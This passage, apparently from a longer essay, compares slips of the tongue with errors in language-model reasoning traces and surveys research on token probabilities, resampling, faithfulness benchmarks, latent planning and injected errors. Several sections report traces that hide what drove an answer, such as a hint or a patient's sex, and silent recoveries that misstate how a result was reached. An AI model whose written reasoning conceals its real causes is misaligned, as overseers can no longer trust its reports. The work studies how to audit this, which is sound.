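About 95% of slips were legal, but many would be legal by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers randomly reassigned the intruding sounds from real slips to similar positions. When a slip replaced the first consonant of a pair, as in "plue" for "blue", 81% of the real errors were legal, against 78% expected by chance. With only 37 such slips, that difference means little. When a slip replaced the second consonant, as in "dweam" for "dream", all 36 real errors were legal, against 83% expected by chance. So speakers do better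 than chance in some positions, but perhaps not in all.

Legal slips need not come from a stored syllable template either. In 1993 Gary Dell and two colleagues trained a small neural network to produce English words one sound at a time, using the sounds it had already produced. It had no syllable template, yet with suitable settings about 96% of its errors were legal. Recent experience can also shape people's slips. *Speech errors, phonotactic constraints, and implicit learning* reports experiments in which people recited lists of syllables on four days. In some lists, certain consonants appeared only at the start or only at the end of a syllable, and people's slips followed these made-up restrictions too.

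Dell's network is a reason for caution in applying the argument to traces, because a language model also produces a sequence one element at a time. We should expect its errors to be mostly well formed whether or not it plans ahead, so an error such as "7 × 8 = 54", with a number in the right place, is poor evidence of a plan. Garrett's argument from stranded endings is stronger than the argument from legal sounds, because it depends on which parts moved and which stayed behind.

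### Slips that nobody hears

Some speech errors are too small to hear, so people who collect errors by ear can't write them down. In 1990 Mowrey and MacKay recorded the electrical activity of their own tongue muscles while they repeated "Bob flew by Bligh Bay". As Frisch and Wright recount, 48 of 150 recordings contained tongue activity where it didn't belong, usually less than a full "l" would need, and in a number of cases nothing sounded wrong. Mowrey and MacKay argued that errors others had attributed to whole sounds might be faults in muscle control.

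Frisch and Wright tested this idea by measuring the sound itself. Nine people said tongue twisters such as "sit zap zoo sip", which mix "s" and "z". The two sounds differ mainly in voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords, and many of the sounds people made fell in between. Of 65 intended "z" sounds with almost no voicing, 40 still sounded normal to the researchers. In ten other cases, the speaker started on the wrong consonant and slid into the right one without stopping, which produced sequences that English doesn't allow, such as "zs".

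But complete switches were more common than halfway ones. Of 397 intended "s" sounds, about 18 had voicing for most or all of their length, while only about 5 had it for between 30% and 60%. We would expect the opposite if a complete switch were just an extreme case of a small drift. People also made more errors when the result was a real word, as in "zit" for "sit". This supports Dell and Reich's finding with measurements that don't depend on a listener's ear.

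Acoustic evidence also suggests that a speaker can have two sounds active at once. Alderete, Baese-Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Cascading activation in phonological planning and articulation*, measured 86 natural slips in which speakers confused "b" with "p", "d" with "t" or "g" with "k". These pairs differ mainly in the delay before the vocal cords start to vibrate. When someone said "b", "d" or "g" by mistake, the delay averaged 14.0 milliseconds, compared with 12.0 in matched correct words. When someone said "p", "t" or "k" by mistake, it averaged 51.2 milliseconds, compared with 58.2. In both cases the delay shifted slightly towards that of the intended sound. This is good evidence for part of the classic argument, because the intended sound affected speech even though the speaker never fully produced it.

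### Where a wrong token comes from

A reasoning trace is already text, so nobody can mishear it. But as with the wrong square root of 169, the text doesn't show whether a wrong token was an unlucky draw or the token the network rated most likely. In two invented examples, a model writes "7 × 8 = 54", with "54" as a single token. In the first, "56" had a probability of 95% and "54" had 2%, so the error was an unlucky draw. In the second, "54" had 70% and "56" had 20%, so the error was the network's most likely output.

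The SFUSED project excludes errors of ignorance, so it would leave out cases like the 70% one. A child who says that seven eights are 54 because she believes it hasn't made a slip of the tongue. An auditor may still care more about the 70% case than about the unlucky draw, because the 70% case shows something about what the network computes.

The two errors also respond differently to the temperature setting. From the formula for token probabilities, the odds between the two answers are

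p(56) / p(54) = exp((z_56 − z_54) / T)

where z_56 and z_54 are the network's scores. In the unlucky case, the odds are 47.5 to 1 in favour of "56" at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to about 2,256 to 1, and the error nearly disappears. Doubling it takes the square root, and the odds drop to about 7 to 1. When the network prefers "54", the odds are 3.5 to 1 in favour of the error, and halving the temperature raises them to about 12 to 1. Lowering the temperature therefore removes unlucky draws but makes preferred errors more frequent. A collector who mixes traces from different temperatures without recording the setting could mistake a change in the setting for a change in the model.

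A third possibility is that the model copied the wrong item. The problem might mention a hall with 54 chairs, and the model might have written 54 where the product belonged. A miscopied number can be the most probable token or a less probable one that happened to be sampled, so a record of the error needs separate entries for the number's source and the token's probability.

### Logging and rerunning

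The simplest way to tell an unlucky draw from a preferred error is to save the probabilities of each chosen token and its most likely alternatives while the model writes. Otherwise, someone has to run the same model over the same text again to recover them. Some commercial services don't provide these probabilities.

Resampling doesn't require token probabilities. The auditor cuts the trace just before "54", lets the model continue from there several times, and counts how often the error recurs. Ten runs are plenty for the invented example, since an answer with a 70% chance would appear at least four times in about 99% of sets of ten, while an answer with a 2% chance would appear that often in only about 3 sets out of 100,000. Resampling also catches other wordings of the same mistake, such as "fifty-four", which checking the probability of a single token would miss.

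Rerunning the model from earlier points in the trace can show where an error started. Suppose the previous line contains "7 × 7 = 47", and the model then adds 7. "54" follows correctly from that wrong premise, so its high probability doesn't mean that the model tends to give 54 as the product of 7 and 8. If the auditor cuts the trace before the earlier line, reruns the model, and almost never gets "54" again, the error probably started in that line.

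To test for a copying error, the auditor can change the suspected source. If the hall now has 38 chairs and the model writes "7 × 8 = 38", it was copying. If it still writes "54", the number probably didn't come from the chairs and may have come from another source, such as 6 × 9. People who classify slips of the tongue can't run this test, because they can't change a word and have the speaker say the sentence again. The SFUSED analysts instead search up to ten words before and after an error for possible sources and choose the most plausible one.

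### Two collections of annotated traces

Researchers have built large collections of faulty traces, though for other purposes. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains over 1,000 traces from four language models on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. Two experts labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps at fault. The two main problems they looked for were post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps justify an answer the model had already reached, and spurious chains, in which the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common specific sign was a skipped step, at about 24%.

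The experts agreed well, with scores from 0.81 to 0.97 on Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). But they reached these scores after discussing disagreements, and they discarded cases they couldn't resolve.

Agreement between readers doesn't show that they were right about the model. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the internal reasoning directly, so they used visible signs as a substitute. But a reader would find no visible sign in traces like those from the medical experiment, where the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis and the trace never mentioned it, so the labels are better evidence of suspicious writing than of unfaithfulness.

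In the benchmark's comparison of automatic detectors, language models that judged the traces by reading them did best, and methods based on token probabilities did worst. Part of the gap may exist because the judges and the human experts relied on the same visible signs. Still, the result is a reason not to expect too much from logged probabilities. They can distinguish a "54" sampled by bad luck from one to which the model assigned high probability, but a model can also assign high probability to every token of an account that leaves out the real cause.

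Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, ask whether each step follows from the documents the model received. They call this context faithfulness and distinguish it from faithfulness to the model's own process. A model that misreads a document and reasons openly from the misreading can be faithful to its process but not to the document.

To find categories of error, they had a language model criticise the steps of many traces in its own words. They grouped more than 30,000 criticisms by similarity into 138 clusters, then merged these by hand into eight categories. The category closest to a copying error is "confusion", which covers steps that take information from the documents but attach it to the wrong person or thing. Other categories, such as drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises support, are much less like slips.

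People then annotated 437 test traces containing 2,044 steps in total. Among traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended with the correct answer. Pham and colleagues chose traces on which their automatic judges had disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate how often that happens in general. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, 185 of the 389 unfaithful traces (about 48%) ended with the correct answer. The two figures are close, but they count different things, since the first benchmark covers steps that the documents don't support and *FAITHCOT-BENCH* covers signs that the trace doesn't reflect the model's reasoning.

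We can't tell from either figure how the models got to the right answer. The bad step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have bypassed it, as in the triangle problem where it wrote 16 and then used 13. But a collector who looks only at traces with wrong final answers would miss roughly half the faulty traces in these two collections, including every case in which the model recovered from an error. Notes taken in conversation similarly leave out slips that are hard to hear.

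### What a collection of model slips would need

There seems to be no published collection of language models' spontaneous slips that classifies them the way psycholinguists classify human ones. Some recent work instead uses human slips to test machines. For example, in *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025), Alderete, Hui and Mohan tested how well a speech recogniser handles slips from SFUSED.

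The speech databases would still be a good template for such a collection. Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025) built one called SPACER from word substitutions in recorded conversations. It pairs each error with the speaker's repair and with corrections by other people who read the text. An entry for a language model could likewise include the error, any repair the model made, and a reader's correction. It would also need the full prompt, the exact model and temperature, the saved probabilities, and the results of reruns.

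Collectors could find some errors automatically, for instance by checking every line of arithmetic in every trace, regardless of the final answer. For errors that need a reader, two people should search the same traces independently. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. If one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. The estimate will be too low if some errors are harder than others for both readers to spot.

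The direction of influence would be the hardest thing to classify. In "a leading list", we trace the early "l" to "list", which the speaker was already preparing. Suppose a model writes a stray "54" in line 3 of its trace and "54" again in line 6. The first may anticipate the second, or the model may have written the second only because the first was already in the trace. The auditor could correct line 3 and let the model continue from there. If "54" still turns up later, the early error didn't cause the later one, but the model might have worked out the later "54" only when it got there.

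## Testing whether a model has planned a word before writing it

When a stray "54" appears early in a trace and again later, the text alone can't show whether the model had the number ready all along. The grammar of an error is also weak evidence of planning, because a model can make well-formed errors without a plan. If it happens to sample the wrong noun, that noun becomes part of the text, and the model continues with a verb that fits it.

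A better clue is an earlier word that depends on a later one. Speakers who say "a money's aunt" fit the article to the noun that follows it, and a model has to do the same while writing strictly from left to right. One of the researchers who studied planning in Anthropic's Claude gave a simple example in a discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. When someone asks Claude what you call a person who studies the stars, it answers "An astronomer". To predict "An" rather than "A", it has to work out that the next word begins with a vowel. So even training only to predict the next token rewards a model for looking one word further ahead.

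An article and noun can match in a finished text for two reasons. The model may have chosen "astronomer" first and written "an" to suit it, or it may have written "an" for some other reason and then picked a noun that fit. A reader can't tell from the text which happened. A proper test needs a sentence with only one sensible noun, and a way to check whether the model already represented that noun when it wrote the article.

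### One noun, two articles

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, built a test from sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", which continues naturally with "an accountant". Either "a" or "an" can grammatically come next, and the correct choice depends only on the noun that follows.

Latent planning means that a model has an internal representation of a later word that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to write that word at some point after the next token, which is called forward planning. It must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word, which is called backward planning. For example, a representation of "accountant" must help to produce both "accountant" and the "an" before it.

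The backward condition rules out many cases in which a model represents a word before writing it. When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" whichever city was the capital, so there is no backward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without planning anything, so they measured recall separately for each article:

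recall for "an" = (times the model correctly wrote "an") / (times "an" was the right article)

Every model had a recall above 80% for "a". Recall for "an" rose with size, but of these models only the one with 14 billion parameters exceeded 80%. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a", which gave them a recall of 100% for "a" and 0% for "an".

The smaller models may not have known the right nouns. A second task makes this easier to check because it requires only subtraction. The model has to continue a text such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the answer, 1, takes "is" and any larger number takes "are". The two smallest models failed to write "is", the model with 4 billion parameters scored just below chance, and those with 8 billion or more were always right. But when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right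 number.

So the small models could do the subtraction but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". Either they worked out the number too late to use it for the verb, or they had it in time and didn't use it. The speakers in Garrett's collection, by contrast, always made the accommodations that their slips required.

### When the number gives way to the verb

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the models the wrong verb. The small models mostly gave the right number anyway, but those with 14 and 32 billion parameters did much worse. If three dogs remained and the text already said "Now there is", these larger models tended to write "1", which agrees with the verb but gets the subtraction wrong.

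A wrong number in a trace can come from a faulty calculation or from a small word written just before it. The larger models were better at fitting the verb to a number they had not yet written, but they were also more likely to fit the number to a verb they had already written. In the models that plan best, agreement between verb and number could therefore have either explanation.

The result was similar but weaker for articles. After the wrong article, the most accurate models still wrote the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases, producing phrases like "a accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the plan for the noun was sometimes strong enough to override the grammar. In the other cases the models wrote something else, so the article also had some influence.

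### Removing the plan and boosting it

To find out whether "accountant" was active before "an", Hanna and Ameisen had to look at the activations. These are hard to read directly, because each number in the list usually takes part in representing many different things. They used transcoders, which are additional networks that imitate one part of each layer in a more readable form. A transcoder takes in the activations h that enter that part and computes

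z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h′ approximates the output of the part of the model that the transcoder imitates, f is a simple function that sets many values to zero, and training determines the W and b terms. The entries of z are called features, and each transcoder has 163,840 of them. Training pushes nearly all of them to zero for any given token, so the few that remain active tend to stand for something recognisable. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens that it makes more likely.

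Researchers can then trace which features activate which others and draw the result as a circuit. In the circuit for the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the model had written an article. The "accountant" features activated other features that made "an" more likely.

A circuit is a simplified account, partly because transcoders don't imitate the model perfectly. Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested it by changing the activations and watching what the model did. In examples a model had got right, they set the planning features to zero, and the probability of the correct article fell. In examples it had got wrong, they multiplied the same features by five, and the probability rose sharply. Both effects appeared almost only where "an" was correct. This makes sense if "a" is the default, since a model needs no plan to write the more common article. As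 a control, they changed the same number of randomly chosen features. Removing these occasionally did harm, but boosting them didn't help.

Alternatively, the "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, through a learned association, without any step that works back from the noun to its article. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, so that only the direct connection could act. The effects were much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through the intermediate features for "an".

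A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word containing a space, in which case writing "an" would just be starting the word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan when they write "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1 dog" is a much less plausible single unit. This weakens the objection, although "there is 1" is itself a common phrase.

The ability didn't carry over to every task that seems similar. In Spanish, where the noun decides between "el" and "la", recall for "la" never exceeded 60%, and interventions had little effect because the models had few planning features to change. In Chinese, the noun determines which measure word comes before it, much as English speakers say a "loaf" of bread. Using ten sentences, the researchers replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. The measure word changed as expected in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more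 often in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks where planning improves their predictions most. If so, a model may plan the noun that follows an article without planning the arguments it writes.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

An easier method than intervention is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the model's activations. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied one at the point where a model chooses between "a" and "an". In the late layers, the probe could predict the word after the article. Agreement peaked at about 90% when any of the top five candidates counted as a match. This fits the accountant experiment well, but a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

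Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later numbers, though the model needs no plan to add two. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes three ways in which valid future options might show up in a model's activations. The activations may encode facts about the situation from which the options follow, the model may have worked out the consequences of each option, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the options itself. More than one of these can be true. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises the related possibility that the information is there because it helps the model predict the next word. If a text is about a firm's finances, for instance, the model needs that fact to predict the next word, and a probe could use the same fact to predict that "accountant" will appear later.

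Hanna and Ameisen showed how much the results of a probe and an intervention can differ. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They used a probe at the end of the prompt to predict which of four animals would appear. The probe did best on Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, where its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly all layers.

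Then they replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with activations from a story that had led to a different animal. If those activations held the plan, the model should have written the other story's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change. The words before the animal were also too general to suggest preparation. For example, one story had "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" could also describe a cat.

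The models may still have had a plan even though the replacement failed, because the researchers changed the activations at only one token and a model could have stored the relevant information at several. But anyone who relied on the probe would have reported a plan that the experiment failed to confirm.

### Planning a rhyme

An article comes just one word before its noun, but rhyme can test for planning further ahead, because a poet who knows how a line must end can prepare for it from the start. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote its second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

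The planned word influenced the words before it as well as the line's ending, since "Like a starving" leads up to an animal and "a powerful" doesn't. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, and they note that their method may have missed some.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that the evidence consists of a small number of persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check. They ran a simpler test on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged a model's activations near the end of many first lines and took the difference:

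v = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the original rhyme)

Adding v at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, steers the model towards the new rhyme. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

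Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line had prepared for the rhyme by removing the first line and the final word, then asking the model to complete what was left. For example, even a reader who has never seen the first line would naturally complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light". In all 23 models, the completions matched the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme at a similar rate, so the topic of the first line can't fully explain the result. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, starting from about 1 billion parameters.

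Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning of this kind. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger Qwen-3 models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is good evidence of forward planning, since even the best of these models rhymed only about 60% of the time without interference. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and asked the model to finish each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the steered wording, though different, didn't seem to lead to the new rhyme any better.

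This result shows why the exact definition of planning matters. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also requires a feature that represents a later token and influences the words in between. But its test only checks whether suppressing the feature changes those words, not whether they prepare for the later token. In the larger Qwen-3 models, steering the rhyme changed the words in between more than random sampling would, so these models would come much closer to passing this test than Hanna and Ameisen's.

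### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) investigated which token holds a model's information about its coming rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break could predict the rhyme word. But on ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead, about the average distance to the rhyme word, did no better than guessing from token frequency.

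Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which replaces the activations at one token with those from a run on a different text. For example, when the first line ended in "fright", they took activations from a version ending in "fear" and inserted them at the last word or at the line break. In one case, the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", a word that wasn't in the prompt.

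Patching the last word worked in most models with 3 billion parameters or more. Patching the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where it produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). Around the 30th of this model's 62 layers, the influence moves from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Patching only what those five heads carried from the last word produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, about nine-tenths of the full effect.

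In every other model, changing the line break had almost no effect, even where a probe could detect the rhyme there. These models apparently took the rhyme from the last word of the first line each time they used it.

| | Models | What the researchers changed | Did the rhyme change? | Did earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for particular words, at the line break | Yes, in 70% of 25 poems | Yes, in the examples examined |
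| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | Features for rhyme sounds, at the end of the first line | In about 40% of cases in the larger models | Little sign of it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, up to 32 billion | Average activations, at the last word or the line break | In most models, about as often as they rhyme normally | Yes, more than chance in all 23 |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, up to 70 billion | Activations from another prompt, at the last word or the line break | At the last word in most; at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | No direct test |

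Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Changing the activations at the last word of a line is much like changing the word itself. If a model only attends to "fright" when it reaches the end of the next line, making "fright" resemble "fear" will change the rhyme, even though the model had not selected "appear" in advance. Changing the rhyme by intervening at the line break is more convincing evidence, because the model must have carried the rhyme forward from the last word. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The two teams' observations agree on the one Gemma model that both found responsive to steering there, but Maar and colleagues also count a representation at the last word as planning.

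The conflict over backward planning is harder to explain, because both teams tested Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which may have pushed the model to the new rhyme so strongly that the wording in between made little difference. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording in between could help the model reach the rhyme. Their test is probably better at detecting weak preparation. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search also missed some of the rhyme features, which would make their steering less complete.

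But a line can pass the test of Maar and colleagues even if the model starts preparing the rhyme only in the line's last few words. The word "golden", for example, may be enough to make the model write "light". This would fit the short-range planning that Hanna and Ameisen found, in which a feature for "night" became active just before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features in ordinary stories, at most about 10% of the outputs contained the word, had adapted to it and made sense. These results most likely mean that many models prepare a rhyme a few words ahead, and that fewer choose it before they begin the line.

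Model size only partly explains planning. Within the Qwen-3 family, planning increased with size, but a Gemma model showed transfer to the line break while Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters, more than twice as large, did not. An auditor would therefore have to test the specific model being audited.

### Plans that strengthen as the text grows

Most of these experiments look for a plan at one fixed place, but a model's plan may also change as it writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models to guess the heights of random British adults, one after another. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses, each from a different starting height, always choosing the most probable token. At each comma, the researchers used the model's activations to predict a number eight tokens later, about three guesses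 ahead. They measured the fit as

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the number that the model went on to write, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average. A value of 0 means that the activations predict no better than the average, and 1 means a perfect prediction. As the model's own guesses accumulated, R² rose to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and close to 1.0 for a Qwen model.

Yan and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

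P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

Here I is the text so far and s is a possible complete response. They propose that a model at first relies on P(s), its general expectations, because text written by people is slightly unfamiliar to it and leaves many responses open. The model's own text is more familiar and narrows the options, so the plan shifts early on and then settles. This would explain why activations near the start predict much later text poorly.

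The height experiment is weaker evidence for planning than the accountant experiment because it has no intervention. The regression had only 69 examples at each position and thousands of activation values to choose from, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. R² could also have risen simply because the model fell into a repeating pattern, such as 0, 2, 4, 6, which makes later numbers easy to predict from earlier ones. Yan and colleagues asked for independent guesses to reduce this problem, but a model that always picks the most likely token may repeat itself anyway.

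In a second experiment, they showed each model 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and asked for more. They then used 64 of the model's own numbers as the examples. When the true average was 10, the Llama model's first new number averaged −1.9 after the random examples and 9.4 after its own, as the theory predicts. But Llama's difference was statistically significant for only five of seven distributions, and in two of those five its answers were further from the true average after its own numbers. None of Qwen's differences was significant.

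A reasoning trace can be thousands of tokens long, and the model writes nearly all of it. If plans do settle as the text grows, an auditor who looks for a planned answer only at the start may miss one that forms halfway through. Repeating the intervention at several points would test this directly. However, Yan and colleagues warn that ordinary prose may not show the pattern they found in lists of numbers.

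### From a type of error back to its cause

Garrett also used the type of a slip to infer the level of planning at which it occurred. Researchers can check this kind of inference in a model by deliberately damaging it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that switched off attention heads in 11 models until their answers resembled the speech of people with aphasia. The target was Broca's aphasia, in which speech is fragmentary, Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense, or aphasia in general. A classifier trained on patients' transcripts judged the resemblance. With 101 heads switched off, one Llama model's retelling of Cinderella became "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

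The search reached its target in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. If the type of error revealed which part had failed, the same damage should have produced the same type of error on other prompts. But the models with Broca-like or Wernicke-like damage showed the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts, though they still had trouble with language. The damage for the two types also overlapped heavily, with the two sets in a typical pair sharing about 54% of the heads in the smaller one.

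The search method may partly explain this, because it looked for heads that produced one type of error in a single answer. When the researchers instead added the average difference between patients' transcripts and other people's to a model's activations, the intended type of error appeared in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts. So a type of error can have a stable cause in a model even though a single answer doesn't reveal it. For the same reason, a number that appears too early in a trace may look like a human anticipation error without coming from anything like a plan.

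### A planned word and the reason for it

Suppose a model ends its reasoning about a medical case with "the most likely cause is an ulcer". An auditor removes the features for "ulcer" just before the article, and the model writes "a" instead of "an", followed by a different diagnosis. This shows that the model had the diagnosis ready one word before writing it, but not how it arrived at the diagnosis. The model could have inferred it from the symptoms, copied it from a hint in the prompt or been swayed by the patient's sex, and it would have written "an" in each case.

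Circuits can sometimes go further, because researchers can trace what activated the "ulcer" features. Researchers used this kind of analysis in the trigonometry example, where a model worked backwards from a hint and its trace concealed this. Hanna and Ameisen couldn't study such cases in Qwen-3 because the models they had transcoders for struggle with tasks that complex. They expect the method to work when the answer is a single token. It is harder to apply when a hidden goal influences a whole response and no single word reveals it.

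Maar and colleagues regard such misleading traces as evidence of planning. They argue that if a prompt suggests a wrong answer and the model then writes reasons for it, the model must have been considering that answer before it wrote the reasons. But the rhyming experiments suggest that the model could instead look back at the hint in the prompt at every step, just as most of Ma and Rui's models seem to look back at the last word of the first line. It then wouldn't have to store the answer anywhere else.

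In principle, an auditor could tell these possibilities apart by changing the activations after the hint without changing the hint. But the trace would be incomplete in both cases if it left out the hint.

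## Putting a wrong step into a reasoning trace and watching what follows

An auditor who can't access a model's activations may still be able to edit its reasoning trace. People who study slips of the tongue mostly have to wait for a speaker to make one, although psychologists can also provoke slips in the laboratory. With a language model, an experimenter can write the error directly into the trace, as long as the model will continue from text it didn't write.

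*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) gives an example in which a girl has 5 apples and the model writes "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The experimenter changes this step to "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model continues with "So she has 8 apples total", that is a silent bypass. If it writes "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7", that is an open correction. If it writes "She now has 12 apples", the error has propagated.

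The experimenter starts with a trace that led to the right answer, so that a wrong answer afterwards probably comes from the injected error. The experimenter deletes the steps after the error because they would still contain the right total. At a temperature above zero, some continuations would reach a wrong answer even without the error, so a careful experimenter also reruns the model from the unaltered step and compares the results.

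### Two early versions of the test

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second language model rewrote one sentence of each trace to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of an invented people called Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer, the share of all Huhulians who own at least four, is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the 24% in the trace was changed to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

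They plotted how often the final answer stayed the same against how far into the trace the mistake came, and measured the area above the curve. This area is 0 if mistakes never changed the answer and 1 if they always did. It was 0.52 for algebra problems but only 0.07 for the easiest science questions. In a related test, they compared the model's answers with and without a trace. On seven of the eight question sets, having a trace changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for the one with 175 billion. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without written steps.

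This method counts all unchanged answers the same, whether the text points out the wrong step or doesn't mention it. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, separated the two cases by reading the continuations. They changed numbers in correct solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 had written to maths word problems, and checked by hand that each wrong number would make the answer wrong if the model used it. When a model still reached the correct answer, they called the recovery faithful if the text identified the error and unfaithful if it didn't. A faithful recovery in this sense gives a valid argument for the answer, but it may not report how the model got there.

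All three models recovered more often when the wrong number was too large by 101 than when it was too large by 1. With larger errors, GPT-4 made more open corrections and fewer silent recoveries, while Claude 3 Opus made slightly fewer open corrections and many more silent recoveries. Yee and colleagues also compared errors in different places, using GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 openly corrected a number most often when the right value already stood in the question or an earlier step, less often when the number was the result of a new calculation, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice. Its rate of silent recovery varied less across these cases.

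From these differences, Yee and colleagues inferred that separate mechanisms produce open and silent recoveries. Garrett reasoned similarly from his finding that word exchanges and sound exchanges are subject to different constraints. GPT-4's results don't require two mechanisms, though. A single internal signal of error could lead to a silent recovery when weak and an open one when strong, so larger errors would turn silent recoveries into open ones. The results for Claude 3 Opus are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence for two mechanisms.

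### Harder questions, more propagation

Jia and Mu ran the test on a much larger scale, mainly using Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They took questions from GSM8K (school-level maths word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). From 11,390 questions, they kept the 7,691 that Gemma answered correctly in at least three steps. They injected errors a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through each trace, producing 21,238 labelled continuations.

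| | Accuracy before any injected error | Error propagation | Open correction | Silent bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |

The model followed the wrong step more often on question sets that were harder for it. On GSM8K, the written steps hardly affected its answers.

However, the errors differed as well as the questions. In GSM8K, Jia and Mu had changed numbers and arithmetic signs. In the other two sets, they had inserted false statements, such as that a wrong option was clearly correct. False statements may be more misleading than wrong numbers. To test this, they put false statements into GSM8K traces and wrong numbers into traces for some of the harder tasks, including BBH's multistep arithmetic task, which consists of long calculations with nested brackets. The percentages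 show how often the error propagated.

| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or sign | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

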